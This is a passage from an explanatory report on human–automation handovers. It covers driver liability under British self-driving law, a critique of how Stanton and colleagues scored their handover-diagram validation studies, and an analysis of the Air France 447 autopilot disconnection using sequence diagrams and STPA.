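| Between the demand and the end of the transition period | Car | Yes |
| After the person has taken control | Driver | Not for their own driving, but still immune for the results of what the car did earlier, if they have since driven carefully and competently |
| After the transition period has ended without a response | Car | No, unless the offence results from the car breaking its rules for dealing safely with this situation |

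The immunity has other gaps. It covers how the car is driven, not the driver's own condition, so it is no defence to being drunk. It doesn't cover unpaid tolls, even if the car set the route. It also doesn't apply if the person has deliberately tampered with the car so that it drives itself where it isn't authorised to.

Nobody had these protections in June 2026, because the part of the Act that lets the government authorise such cars had not yet come into force.

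### Is the actor in the lane responsible?

Under the British rules, the actor that carries out a step isn't always responsible for it. While the car is driving itself, all the steering and braking steps are in the automation's lane. The automation can't be held legally responsible, so the Act requires each authorised car to have an "authorised self-driving entity", a body with general responsibility for keeping the car safe and legal. If the car breaks a traffic law, the government can suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation. This body has no lane in the diagram because it does nothing during the handover.

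The reverse happens at the end of the transition period. A driver who has fallen asleep has no steps in their lane of the diagram, and the car is still steering, but the driver has lost their immunity. Although Part 2 treats the user-in-charge as the driver for legal purposes, it doesn't attribute the car's behaviour to a person who didn't cause it. A prosecutor would still have to show that the driver had committed an offence.

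So owning a step isn't the same as being responsible for it, but the driver's responsibility does depend partly on steps in other lanes. It would be unfair to blame a driver for missing a demand they couldn't have heard, seen or felt, or for failing to finish a two-minute dialogue in ten seconds. The Act's requirements for a perceptible demand, a long enough period and a second alert are meant to prevent this, and an engineer can check a diagram for all three.

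The timing of these steps could also decide a court case. A person who claims immunity has to prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and, usually, that the transition period hadn't ended. They could hardly prove this from memory after a crash, so the car would need to record when it issued the demand, when the period ended and when the driver pressed the buttons. A designer can mark these events on the diagram and give the recorder its own lane.

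## Do drivers do what the diagram predicts?

A handover diagram predicts what the driver will do at each step. To check these predictions, Stanton and colleagues compared the diagrams with videos of drivers in two simulators. They later filmed 65 more drivers in a simulator and 16 on the M40 motorway. Drivers' actions matched the diagrams well in all four studies. However, the car prompted drivers to do most of what the diagrams predicted, and the team's score for the match depends partly on a list the researchers had to choose.

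### Scoring a handover

The team took its scoring method from signal detection theory, which describes how well an observer picks out a signal, such as a blip on a radar screen, from the noise around it. The team treated the diagram as the observer and the driver's behaviour as the signal. An analyst watches the video with a list of the driver's steps from the diagram and sorts what happens into four categories.

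| | The driver did it | The driver didn't do it |
|---|---|---|
| **The diagram predicted it** | Hit | False alarm |
| **The diagram didn't predict it** | Miss | Correct rejection |

Suppose the diagram has a box for repeating a hazard warning aloud. Repeating the warning counts as a hit, and staying silent counts as a false alarm. If a driver puts both hands on the wheel and then takes them off, that counts as a miss because the diagram has no box for it.

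An analyst can count hits, misses and false alarms by watching the video. Correct rejections are harder to count because they are things the driver didn't do, such as opening the window or phoning a friend, and the team accepts that their number could be infinite. The analysts therefore need a list of things that might have happened.

### Two simulators, then a third study and a motorway

The experiment in which drivers preferred a countdown to a spoken dialogue used a desktop simulator with a gaming seat, a steering wheel, pedals and three screens. The 49 drivers, aged 17 to 86, played a memory game on a tablet while the simulated car drove itself. In the countdown design, they had 60 seconds to press a button and take over. In the read-back design, the car stated a hazard, the current lane, the speed, the next exit and the next action, and the driver repeated each one. In the question design,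 the car asked about the same five things. Each driver took back control three times with each design, and the team scored the second takeover. A fourth design added lights and seat vibration to the read-back, but the team left it out of this analysis.

The full-vehicle simulator was a Land Rover Discovery Sport facing three screens. In it, 60 drivers tried a countdown and three versions of the read-back. The second version highlighted nearby vehicles on the head-up display, and the third added seat vibration and lights. Between the two experiments, the team changed the designs to make them more pleasant to use and amended the diagrams to match.

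The 65 drivers in the third study used the ten-lane question design from the previous section. They made three handovers in each of four trials, and the team scored the last one in each trial, when the drivers would be most familiar with the procedure.

*Validating OESDs in an on-road study* (Stanton, Brown and colleagues, 2021) reports strong correlations between what the diagram predicted and what drivers did on British motorways. The team recruited 24 people who had already used a similar interface in a simulator, but equipment and recording failures left usable data from 16. Each participant drove at about 58 miles per hour in the left lane of the M40, let the car take over for eight to ten minutes, and then took back control, repeating this sequence until they had done it three times. An experimenter in the back seat operated the handover system. The diagram predicted 15 steps per handover,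 so a driver could score up to 45 hits over the three handovers.

The table gives typical scores for one driver. They are averages for the third study and medians for the others. The M40 column gives the total score across all three handovers.

| | Desktop simulator | Full-vehicle simulator | Third simulator study | M40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 49 | 60 | 65 | 16 |
| Hits | Shown only on a chart | 8 with the countdown, 17 with read-back | 10 | 45 |
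| Misses | 1 with the countdown, 2 otherwise | 0 with the countdown, 2 otherwise | 2 | 1 |
| False alarms | 1 with read-back or questions | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct rejections | 12 to 16 | 13 to 22 | 45 | 17 |
| Agreement between raters (κ) | 0.773 | 0.819 | 0.718 | 0.781 |
| Median φ | Above 0.8 for each design | Above 0.8 for each design | Above 0.8 | 0.92 |

On the M40, 702 of the 720 predicted steps (97.5%) took place. Drivers also did 29 things that the diagram hadn't predicted, or about three for every five handovers.

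(The averages for the third study don't fit together well. Ten hits and two misses would mean that the diagram predicted 83% of the behaviours the analysts recorded, but the team reports a median of 100% and a mean very close to it. Either a few drivers account for most of the misses or one of the figures is wrong.)

Some drivers also scored poorly, which the medians don't show. In the desktop simulator, about a quarter of drivers using the countdown had a φ of roughly 0.7 or less. One driver in the third study scored zero in one trial after taking control without going through any of the dialogue.

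### Working out φ

The team used φ to measure the correlation between what the diagram predicted and what the driver did. It is 1 if every predicted step happens and nothing else on the list does, 0 if the predictions and the behaviour are unrelated, and −1 if the driver does the exact opposite. Writing H for hits, M for misses, FA for false alarms and CR for correct rejections,

φ = (H × CR − FA × M) / √[(H + FA)(H + M)(CR + FA)(CR + M)].

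One of the M40 drivers had 45 hits, 2 misses, no false alarms and 16 correct rejections. The numerator of φ is 45 × 16 − 0 × 2 = 720 and the denominator is √(45 × 47 × 16 × 18), or about 780, so φ is 0.92.

With no false alarms, the formula simplifies to

φ = √[H/(H + M) × CR/(CR + M)].

The first fraction is the hit rate, the share of the driver's recorded behaviours that the diagram predicted, here 45 out of 47. The second is the share of the listed surprises that the driver avoided, here 16 out of 18. The analyst chooses the length of that list, and φ changes with it:

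| Possible surprises on the list | Correct rejections | φ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 10 | 0.89 |
| 18 | 16 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 98 | 0.97 |

The driver does the same things in every row, but with a list of 6 instead of 18, the score φ falls from well above the team's pass mark of 0.8 to just under it (0.799 before rounding). As the list gets very long, φ approaches 0.98, the square root of the hit rate.

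### Choosing what drivers might have done

The list for the M40 study consists of the six ways in which its drivers, between them, departed from the diagram. The team counted each of these once per handover, making 18 over three handovers, and subtracted a driver's misses from 18 to get that driver's correct rejections. Multiplying by three is reasonable because the hits also cover three handovers. But another analyst might have grouped three of the six together, since they all concern when the driver gets into position, and the total would then have been 12.

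When the diagram fails to predict what one driver does, this method raises the other drivers' scores, when it should not. The effect here is tiny. Only one driver on the M40 took control early. If that driver had followed the procedure, the list would have had 15 entries, and the driver in the worked example would have scored 0.91 instead of 0.92.

The effect is larger in the full-vehicle simulator. The basic read-back and the version with highlighted vehicles had similar medians for hits (17), misses (2) and false alarms (1), but the median number of correct rejections was 16 for the basic version and 22 for the highlighted one. With these medians, the formula gives about 0.83 for the basic version and 0.86 for the highlighted one. The highlighted version's diagram scores higher because drivers, as a group, departed from it in more ways. With only four correct rejections, the same hits,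 misses and false alarms would give 0.65.

Stanton and colleagues also define correct rejections in two ways. In one part of their paper, they subtract the driver's own misses from all the different misses, as on the M40. In another, they subtract the driver's own false alarms from all the drivers' false alarms. The third study uses the second definition.

The second definition doesn't match the table of four categories. A false alarm is a step that the diagram predicted, so when a driver carries out a step that another driver skipped, it already counts as a hit. Counting it again as a correct rejection counts one prediction twice. If the analysts count every false alarm rather than each kind once, the number of correct rejections also grows with the number of drivers. That may be why the third study has 45 correct rejections, far more than the others. Its average scores would give a φ of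 0.89 with 45 correct rejections and 0.75 with four.

So φ is weak evidence here. The 97.5% figure from the M40 is stronger evidence because it doesn't rely on any list of things drivers might have done, though it still depends on how easy the predictions were.

### How hard were the predictions?

Eight of the 15 steps that the diagram predicted for drivers on the M40 consist of receiving a message: the instruction to get ready, five questions, the request to take control and the confirmation that control has changed hands. Video doesn't show a driver receiving a message, so the analysts had trouble separating these steps from the driver's replies. In practice, an answer to a question was also the evidence that the driver had heard it.

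In five more steps, the driver answers a question from the car. Most people answer when a car asks them a question, especially volunteers in a study of this kind of car. The questions were meant to raise the driver's situation awareness, but the list has no step for answering them correctly.

The two remaining steps are pressing the buttons and getting into a driving position. A driver has to press the buttons to take back control in the normal way, so every completed handover would include that step. Getting into position is the only physical preparation on the list, and drivers had some freedom over when to do it. The diagram did worse on this step, with eight of the 29 misses.

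The researchers concede that counting "receive question" and "answer question" separately may have inflated φ. The effect is probably small. If each question and its answer counted as one step, the driver in the worked example would have 30 hits instead of 45, and φ would fall from 0.92 to 0.91. Double counting can also lower a score, because a driver who skips a question gets two false alarms. The researchers still want both steps in the diagram because a designer has to plan separately for how a message reaches the driver and how the driver replies. That is a good reason to draw two boxes, but the researchers could still have scored each pair as one step.

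The score also ignores how long each step takes, so a driver who answers in two seconds and one who answers in twenty both get a hit. Order affects the score only if an analyst decides to record a step in the wrong place as a miss. On the M40, several drivers who got into position late must have scored both a hit for doing it and a miss for doing it late, because the results contain too few false alarms to account for them all.

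The M40 drivers were also unusually well prepared. Besides their earlier simulator session, they got a sheet with pictures of the displays, watched the safety driver demonstrate the handover several times, and practised it on a test track and then once more on the motorway. The researchers also told them to stay attentive. A buyer who had only skimmed the manual and had spent half an hour watching a film might behave quite differently.

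The desktop study is better evidence on this point. To avoid training effects, the team gave drivers only a short test drive and a brief overview of the spoken system. The drivers were playing a game when the handover began, yet the median φ was above 0.8 for all three designs. This suggests that people can follow the procedure without much rehearsal, at least in a simulator, where they are in no physical danger.

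In all four studies, the designers based the car's dialogue on their own diagram and then tested whether drivers followed it. Carmakers need to know this, because a procedure is useless if nobody follows it, but it is a weak test of whether the method can predict behaviour. The team didn't compare the diagrams with a simpler prediction, such as that drivers would always follow the car's script. That prediction would probably have got most of the 15 steps right. Pedestrian emergencies like those in Banks's simulator would be a harder test, because the driver has to choose between braking, swerving and doing nothing.

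A high score also doesn't mean that a handover is good. The countdown had the highest φ in the desktop simulator, above 0.9, and the typical driver in the full-vehicle simulator did everything the countdown diagram predicted and nothing else. But a countdown has few steps, so its diagram makes fewer predictions that could be wrong. Stanton and colleagues regard it as a poor way to restore situation awareness.

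### Where the 0.8 pass mark comes from

Stanton and colleagues call 0.8 the standard criterion for acceptable validation and cite *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). That paper is about whether two observers put the same cases into the same categories, not about validation. In its main example, two neurologists reviewed the records of patients with possible multiple sclerosis. They chose the same one of four categories for 64 of the 149 patients from Winnipeg.

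Some of that agreement would happen by chance. To allow for this, Landis and Koch use a family of measures called kappa (κ):

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

The neurologists agreed on 43% of the Winnipeg patients. Chance alone would produce about 28% agreement, so κ is about 0.21. Landis and Koch label values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and from 0.81 to 1 "almost perfect". They describe the divisions as "clearly arbitrary" and offer them as benchmarks for discussing their example.

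The citation therefore doesn't support 0.8 as a pass mark for validity. Landis and Koch proposed their labels for κ and didn't make 0.8 a minimum for anything. κ and φ can be very close, though, and both are 0.92 for the driver in the worked example. Someone could reasonably borrow a label from this scale as a rough description of φ, but would still have no reason to call a diagram with 0.81 valid and one with 0.79 invalid.

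The researchers also argue for 0.8 on the grounds that the best methods for predicting human error and task times typically score at least that high. This makes 0.8 a reasonable target for comparing methods, but the comparison would be fairer if everyone counted correct rejections the same way.

The team did use κ for its proper purpose, measuring agreement between analysts. A second analyst scored 10% to 20% of the videos in each study, and κ ranged from 0.718 to 0.819. Stanton and colleagues describe 0.773 as moderate and 0.819 as good, which are more modest labels than the "substantial" and "almost perfect" those values receive on Landis and Koch's scale.

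These figures show that two people can watch the same handover and classify it in much the same way. In the first two studies, however, the second analyst received lists of both the predicted steps and the exceptions. The analysts therefore agreed on when a listed exception occurred, but the check couldn't show whether they would have noticed the same exceptions without the list.

### What the misses taught the designers

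The misses were probably the most useful result for the people designing the car. These are the counts from the M40:

| Unpredicted behaviour | First handover | Second | Third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered the buttons with their thumbs early | 6 | 4 | 5 | 15 |
| Got into a driving position only at the end | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Took their hands off the wheel again | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Failed to get into position when expected | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
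| Got into position before the handover began | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Took control early | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In over half of the misses, drivers rested their thumbs on the two green buttons well before they needed to press them. The researchers took this as a sign that drivers were getting ready, and didn't consider it a safety problem. But a squeeze would then be enough for those drivers to take control in the middle of a question. A designer might want the car to ignore a light or very brief press, while still letting the driver take over deliberately at any moment.

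The diagram has a box for getting into a driving position, but it doesn't show that the driver has to stay in it. Some drivers in the simulators put their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals, then took them off because they had nothing to steer yet. Stanton and colleagues admit they wrongly assumed drivers would hold the position. They suggest putting sensors in the wheel so that the car can prompt drivers who let go. The diagram would then need a new step for the car and an arrow to the driver.

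Late positioning and letting go of the wheel were both more common in the third handover than in the first two, with seven cases against two each time. The numbers are small, and a few drivers could account for most of the cases. But it would make sense for drivers to relax once they had learned that they didn't need their hands on the wheel until the last question. If so, a diagram that fits a driver's first few handovers may fit less well after a month of commuting.

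The researchers reply that none of this was dangerous, because the driver could take as long as necessary. That is true of their prototype, but in a car with a legal time limit on the handover, a driver who gets into position only at the end might run out of time.

Some simulator drivers said they were ready before they had put down the tablet or moved into position, which the four-lane design allowed. Stanton and colleagues suspect that these drivers were impatient with the long dialogue or didn't see the point of finishing it.

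The driver who took control early on the M40 skipped 13 of the 15 steps in that handover and had the study's lowest φ, 0.49. The researchers propose adding a branch for early takeovers, which would make the diagram more useful. But an analyst who draws a branch for every possible shortcut can turn almost any miss into a hit, so a diagram with many branches needs a rule for predicting which one a driver will take.

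Safety researchers distinguish between work as imagined, which is how planners and managers think people do a job, and work as done, which is how people actually do it. A sequence diagram drawn before anybody has used the system shows work as imagined. The M40 team concluded that what drivers did matched the diagram for 14 of the 16 drivers, those with a φ above 0.8. Only four drivers met the stricter standard of doing everything in the diagram and nothing unexpected in all three handovers. The team saw no sign of mode confusion in any handover.

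(The team gives two accounts of the other two drivers. Its discussion says that both took control early in one handover, but its results list only one early takeover. The second driver completed 44 of the 45 predicted steps and scored badly because of eight misses.)

The match is also limited, because the diagram describes only what an attentive driver does when asked to take over. The researchers suggest drawing versions for drivers who are tired, bored or too trusting of the automation, and comparing them with the original. Those versions would be harder to draw accurately, but more useful to designers who want to know how handovers go wrong.

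### Would other analysts get the same result?

Nobody has tested whether two analysts given the same facts would draw the same diagram, or whether one analyst would draw it the same way a year later. The M40 team calls this a shortcoming and points out that engineers have used the method for more than 60 years without such evidence. The lack of testing matters for φ because each analyst decides how finely to divide the driver's behaviour. One might draw a single box for "get ready", while another draws separate boxes for stopping the game, putting down the tablet, sitting up and looking at the road. The same driver would score one hit with the first diagram and four with the second.

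Such a test is feasible. In *Validating the strategies analysis diagram*, Cornelissen, McClure, Stanton and colleagues assessed the reliability and validity of another kind of diagram, which shows the different strategies people can use to do a task.

As of December 2026, no group outside the original team appears to have repeated the handover studies. The closest independent work applies the same four categories to a different method. In *Assessing the reliability and validity of an FRAM model*, Grabbe, Arifagic and Bengler (2022) tested a model of overtaking on a country road built with the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM). This method describes a system as a network of functions and traces how a change in one spreads to the others. The researchers put 40 drivers in a simulator, made the car ahead brake and weave unpredictably, and checked which parts of the drivers' performance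 became more variable.

Their criterion for a correct rejection was much harder to meet. They picked functions that, according to the model, the change shouldn't affect directly, such as judging the speed of oncoming traffic, and measured whether these stayed the same. In the basic scenario without time pressure, all five of those functions changed. The model had 22 hits, 5 misses, 1 false alarm and no correct rejections.

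Grabbe and colleagues reported that 79% of these predictions were right. They didn't use φ because they thought it was too harsh for such a broad model, and they noted that there was no agreed pass mark for validity. Their four counts give a φ of −0.09, so although the model was right about most of the things that would change, its predictions didn't distinguish them from the things that wouldn't. When the researchers made the oncoming cars faster instead, only 53% of the predictions were right. They concluded that the model had limited predictive validity and that tests like theirs were better for adjusting a model than for certifying it.

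The handover diagrams wouldn't necessarily fail the same test, because predicting how a disturbance spreads through an overtaking manoeuvre is much harder than predicting that a driver will answer a question. But the result shows how much a score can depend on whether the test has a real chance of exposing wrong predictions about what won't happen.

Stanton's other work also suggests that the high scores for handovers don't simply reflect a habit of rating methods highly. In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors*, Hulme and Stanton found only weak to moderate stability and accuracy in three methods for predicting risks. In *Making ergonomics accountable*, Baber and Young (2021) credit Stanton with groundbreaking work on testing such methods and think the field still has much to do.

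An independent team could improve on the handover studies without much extra equipment. Several analysts would each draw a diagram from the same description of the car and write down in advance which other behaviours they expected drivers to avoid. A different group would then score the videos without knowing who had drawn which diagram. If the diagrams disagreed, the team could use the videos to see whose assumptions about drivers were wrong.

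## An unplanned handover: Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, the autopilot of an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris returned control to the pilots with no notice, whereas drivers in the planned car handovers had minutes of notice. The aircraft stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. It fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The flight is a hard test for a sequence diagram because the handover surprised the crew and they didn't follow the planned procedure.

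France's air accident investigators, the BEA, reconstructed the flight after search teams recovered its recorders from the seabed in 2011. According to the agency's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the captain left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes before the handover. The two copilots were flying at 35,000 feet, at night and in light turbulence. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected because the measured airspeeds had become unreliable. Ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air.

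The pilot flying raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed. A stall warning sounded briefly, then continuously from 2:10:51. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet before it began to fall. When the captain returned at 2:11:42, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. It hit the sea at 2:14:28 with its nose still 16 degrees up, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

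### The first minute in lanes

The table below is this report's own illustration, based on the investigators' timings. Times are in seconds after 2:10:00. Bold marks where control changed lanes, and italics mark information that failed to cross between lanes. The flight director is a pair of bars on each pilot's main display that show which way to pitch and roll.

| Time | Sensors | Automation | Displays and warnings | Flying pilot | Monitoring pilot |
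|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–5 | Two of the three measured airspeeds drop | **Autopilot disconnects and stall protection ends** | Autopilot alarm sounds; *no message gives the cause* | – | – |
| 6–10 | The third airspeed drops | **Autothrust disconnects**, leaving the thrust fixed | Flight director bars disappear | **Takes the controls**, corrects a roll and raises the nose | Acknowledges |
| 10–16 | Speeds remain unreliable | – | Stall warning sounds twice, for less than a second each time; *it stops too early* | Keeps raising the nose | Asks "What is that?" and notices the loss of speeds; *can't easily see the other pilot's stick movements* |
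| 17–25 | – | – | Messages list lost functions and a maximum speed, *but no minimum*; an altitude alert starts | Unlocks the thrust | Reads the messages aloud in a disorganised way |
| 26–36 | The speed on the left display becomes valid again | Flight director aims for a climb of 6,000 feet per minute | Bars return | Lowers the nose, but the aircraft keeps climbing | Notices the climb and asks for a descent |
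| 37–50 | The right-hand probe clears | Flight director aims for a climb of 1,400 feet per minute | Bars disappear and return | Reduces the thrust slightly | Changes the source of the flying pilot's speed display; starts calling the captain |
| 51–65 | – | – | Stall warning sounds continuously; *no display shows the angle of the wings to the air* | Selects full thrust and raises the nose | Keeps calling the captain |

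Within about three seconds, the pilots took over three jobs: controlling the flight path, setting the thrust and keeping the aircraft from stalling. In normal operation, an A330's flight control computers prevent a stall even if a pilot holds the stick fully back. When the airspeed readings became unreliable, the computers switched to alternate law, a mode without that protection. The call "I have the controls" covered the first job, but the flying pilot may not have realised that the pilots had also taken over the third, which would be a form of mode confusion. A designer could draw a separate connector for each job and check that the pilots receive all three.

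The pilots were not shown why they had been handed control. The flight control computers have a check designed to detect several blocked probes, and it worked, but the pilots saw only the consequences, such as the loss of autothrust, with no message that the measured speeds disagreed. The maximum speed shown on the message screen may even have led them to think that the danger was flying too fast.

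The thrust was also too low for level flight. The autothrust had just throttled back to slow the aircraft slightly, so it left the engines at 84% of their reference fan speed instead of the 95% needed. The message that the thrust was locked did not indicate that it was too low.

The blocked probes also cut the first stall warnings short. The warning sounds when the wings' angle to the airflow exceeds a threshold that depends on the aircraft's Mach number, its speed relative to the speed of sound. With all three Mach readings falsely low, the threshold jumped to about 10 degrees and the warning stopped. BEA calculated that it should have continued until about 2:10:15 and sounded again from 2:10:17 to 2:10:19. The displays lane therefore needs an arrow from the sensors to the stall warning, even though the probes don't measure the wings' angle.

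Finally, the monitoring pilot switched the source of the flying pilot's speed reading just as the original source was about to recover. The switch was well meant, but it delayed the return of a valid speed to the flying pilot's display.

### Flying is a continuous task

Stanton and colleagues acknowledge that the diagrams suit discrete events better than continuous activities such as steering. The box labelled "raises the nose" looks the same whether the pilot moves the stick slightly or pulls it all the way back.

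The size of the movement mattered. If thrust balances drag, an aircraft that trades speed for height keeps ½v² + gh constant, where v is its true airspeed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is its height. An aircraft that starts at 460 knots therefore loses about 80 knots in a climb of 3,000 feet. The usual margin before the stall warning at that height and speed is about 40 knots on the speed display, or roughly 60 knots of true airspeed. The climb alone was enough to use up this margin, even before allowing for the low thrust.

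On another Airbus that lost reliable speeds in cruise, the pilots also pulled the nose up when the autopilot disconnected and set off the stall warning several times. They responded by pushing the nose down hard, and their altitude varied by less than 600 feet. A diagram of that flight could begin with the same boxes as a diagram of flight 447.

The investigators' simulation of flight 447 suggests that without any stick movements, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, but its pitch and altitude would have changed little. The pilot's most important task was to hold the pitch steady, and a chart made of separate actions has no obvious place for that.

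Stanton and colleagues suggest that a notation developed for hierarchical task analysis could help sequence diagrams show continuous activities. They also want a way to mark interruptions. Huddlestone and Stanton (2016) presented the notation in *New graphical and text-based notations for representing task decomposition hierarchies*, using ideas from software engineering to make hierarchical task analysis easier to read and draw. It covers the order of tasks and the conditions that start and end them.

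For flight 447, an analyst could draw a long bar in the flying pilot's lane for holding the pitch steady and the wings level. The bar would start when the autopilot disconnected and end when someone or something else took control. A second bar would show the monitoring pilot watching the flight path, with a break while that pilot read the messages. The break would be hard to overlook because the aircraft was by then climbing at about 6,000 feet per minute, or 700 feet in seven seconds.

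A bar shows that somebody should be flying, but not how well they are doing it. The analyst would need to plot pitch, speed and altitude beside the lanes to show that.

### Seeing, hearing and acting at once

Each pilot also had several tasks at once. The flying pilot was controlling roll and pitch while looking for the cause of the problem, and the monitoring pilot had to read messages and watch the aircraft. A single lane for each pilot wouldn't show whether that pilot could do all of their tasks at the same time.

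Multimodal critical path analysis divides a person's work by the senses and abilities it uses. It can have separate lanes for seeing, hearing and acting, as well as for thinking and speaking. Stanton and colleagues propose bringing this idea into sequence diagrams. Two tasks can overlap if they use different lanes and neither depends on the other. Otherwise, one has to wait:

start time of a task = latest finish time of all the tasks it has to wait for.

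The finish time is the start time plus the task's duration, and the chain of waiting tasks that finishes last is the critical path.

Suppose the monitoring pilot takes seven seconds to read the messages, two to check the attitude and altitude, and two to ask for a descent. Reading and checking both use the eyes, so the pilot must do them in turn and finishes the request after 11 seconds. If a synthetic voice read out the messages, the pilot could check the aircraft while listening and finish the request after four seconds. The two-second times are assumptions, but the calculation shows how a designer could compare the two arrangements.

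The hearing lane would also show the drawback of using a voice. The altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnecting and the continuous stall warning. The pilots would have had to hear the voice over both the alert and their conversation.

Separate lanes can also make the work look easier than it is. The investigators cite studies in which people under a heavy workload missed or disregarded alarms, especially when the sounds conflicted with what they saw. A pilot whose hearing lane is free may still miss a warning, so the diagram needs a separate step for recognising it.

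### Putting times on the steps

Stanton and colleagues want future diagrams to include error data as well as handover times. On flight 447, the pilots had 46 seconds between taking over and the continuous stall warning. In that time they needed to steady the aircraft, work out that the speeds were wrong, remember the right procedure and start it.

The time available after the warning was even shorter. Vibrations that may have been buffet, the shaking caused by disturbed air over the wings, began about two seconds later. Four seconds after that, they had probably reached a level that test pilots considered a deterrent to pulling up further. A timeline would also show that the captain could not help for the first minute and a half. The monitoring pilot began calling him at 2:10:50, and he arrived 52 seconds later.

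Designers could time tasks in a simulator, but the times would probably be too short if the pilots knew what was coming. The copilots had practised flying with unreliable speeds, but not at high altitude, and the training scenario had no fault messages. In the real event, they had to deal with surprise and a screen full of messages before they could begin the procedure. A useful diagram would therefore include both a typical and a slow time for each step.

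### When crews leave the planned sequence

Before the accident, an analyst working from the official procedure would have drawn a sensible sequence in which the pilots steady the aircraft and recognise that the airspeed readings are unreliable. They switch off the autopilot, autothrust and flight directors, set the pitch and thrust from a table, and then identify the faulty source.

In reports and statements from 17 similar events, crews rarely used the unreliable-speed procedure, and many found the stall warning inconsistent with the situation. BEA concluded that because a procedure existed, the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities considered the risk under control as long as the known events caused no large departure from the flight path. A diagram showing only the procedure would have encouraged the same mistake. Some drivers in the car studies also skipped steps, but a pilot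 who does so at the edge of an airliner's safe speed range has far less room for error.

The diagram might still have exposed a weakness in Air France's version of the procedure. Crews had to perform the emergency steps from memory if the speed problem dangerously affected the flight. If they judged that it didn't, they went to a longer procedure that didn't remind them to switch off the flight directors. An analyst applying Coburn's rule that every decision needs new information would have asked how the crew could make this judgement without reliable speeds.

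The autopilot and autothrust would stay off until a pilot pressed a button, but because the crew had left the flight directors on, their bars came back automatically whenever enough of the data passed the computers' validity checks. Four seconds before the continuous stall warning began, the bars returned with a target climb rate of 1,400 feet per minute. They soon indicated a nose-up attitude, and the flying pilot may have followed them.

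The investigators also suspect that the flying pilot feared overspeed. The wind noise and shaking could have suggested it, and the speed display briefly indicated acceleration. About 50 seconds after the continuous stall warning began, the flying pilot mentioned an impression that "we have speed", and later tried to extend the speedbrakes. But the same pilot had earlier selected full thrust, which is consistent with responding to a stall. What the pilot believed can't be determined from the flight recordings. A box marked "hears stall warning" also leaves this out, so an analyst would need to add what the pilot takes the warning to mean.

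Error branches are one way to do this. After the warning, the pilot might lower the nose, use the full thrust and nose-up attitude taught for take-off, dismiss the warning as false, or fail to notice it. Each response would put the aircraft in a different state. But four possible responses to each of three warnings would already give 4³ = 64 paths, so the analyst would have to choose among them, using data on how often each error happens and how serious it is. The 17 earlier events could help the analyst estimate frequency, but looking only at how they ended would lead the analyst to underestimate the danger.

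An unlikely branch, in which the stall warning stops during a stall, would have been worth drawing. When all three measured speeds fall below 60 knots, the computers reject the readings for the angle of the wings to the air, and the warning stops. This prevents false warnings when there is too little airflow for a reliable reading. Deep in the stall, though, lowering the nose could make the readings valid again and restart the warning, while raising it could silence the warning. At least twice, the flying pilot responded to the renewed warning by raising the nose. The aircraft may already have been beyond recovery, but a designer could see from the diagram that the wrong action could stop the warning and the right one could restart it.

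### Searching for unsafe control actions

To draw error branches, an analyst must first identify the possible errors. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed by the American engineer Nancy Leveson, makes this more systematic. It starts with the losses to prevent, such as deaths, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as an aircraft flying too slowly. The analyst then draws a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system, what commands they give and what feedback they receive.

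The analyst checks each command for four ways it could be unsafe. These examples apply these four ways to the flying pilot's control of pitch on flight 447. They are illustrations based on the accident timeline, not results of a published STPA study.

| How a command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing when the system needs it | The pilot doesn't lower the nose when the continuous stall warning begins |
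| Given when it causes a hazard | The pilot raises the nose sharply in cruise, with little speed to spare |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The pilot lowers the nose more than a minute after the continuous warning began |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The pilot responds to the request for a descent, but stops before the climb ends |

The analyst can do the same for the automation. If a flight director displays a climb command during a stall, that command is unsafe, even if every computer is working as designed. A chart of the official procedure wouldn't contain this event, because the crew would already have switched the flight director off.

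STPA then looks for reasons why a controller might act unsafely. One reason could be a false belief about the system, such as the flying pilot's possible fear of overspeed. The analyst would trace which feedback could create that belief and which could correct it. For this aircraft, one option would be to show the pilots the angle of the wings to the air.

STPA's lists can become very long because every combination of a command and a situation may need attention, and the method doesn't estimate how likely each entry is. The examples above are easy to find after an accident, but an analyst in 2008 might have listed "raises the nose in cruise" and still judged that a trained pilot wouldn't do it for long.

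A sequence diagram is better at showing when the monitoring pilot looks away, how long the captain takes to arrive and which warnings overlap. It can also give an STPA analyst a first list of commands and feedback, since each connector represents one that could be missing, wrong or late. Huddlestone and colleagues suggest STPA for assessing the safety of airliners with one pilot on board and another on the ground. Ordinary certification covers only the aircraft, so an assessment of this design would also have to include the ground station and its link to the aircraft.

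## Industrial plants and robot cells

The crew of flight 447 had to act within seconds of the handover, whereas engineers repairing a power line must wait until other people have confirmed that the line is dead, however long that takes. A sequence diagram of their work mostly shows permissions and confirmations. Similarly, a worker beside an industrial robot has to know that the arm will stay still before reaching past it.

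### Plant control rooms

Salmon and colleagues list nuclear power and chemical processing as the industries where engineers apply the method. They rely on *A Guide to Task Analysis*, a 1992 handbook by Kirwan and Ainsworth, which describes the diagrams as originally intended to represent complex tasks involving several people. Engineers typically draw them while designing a plant. Some versions mark possible sources of error.

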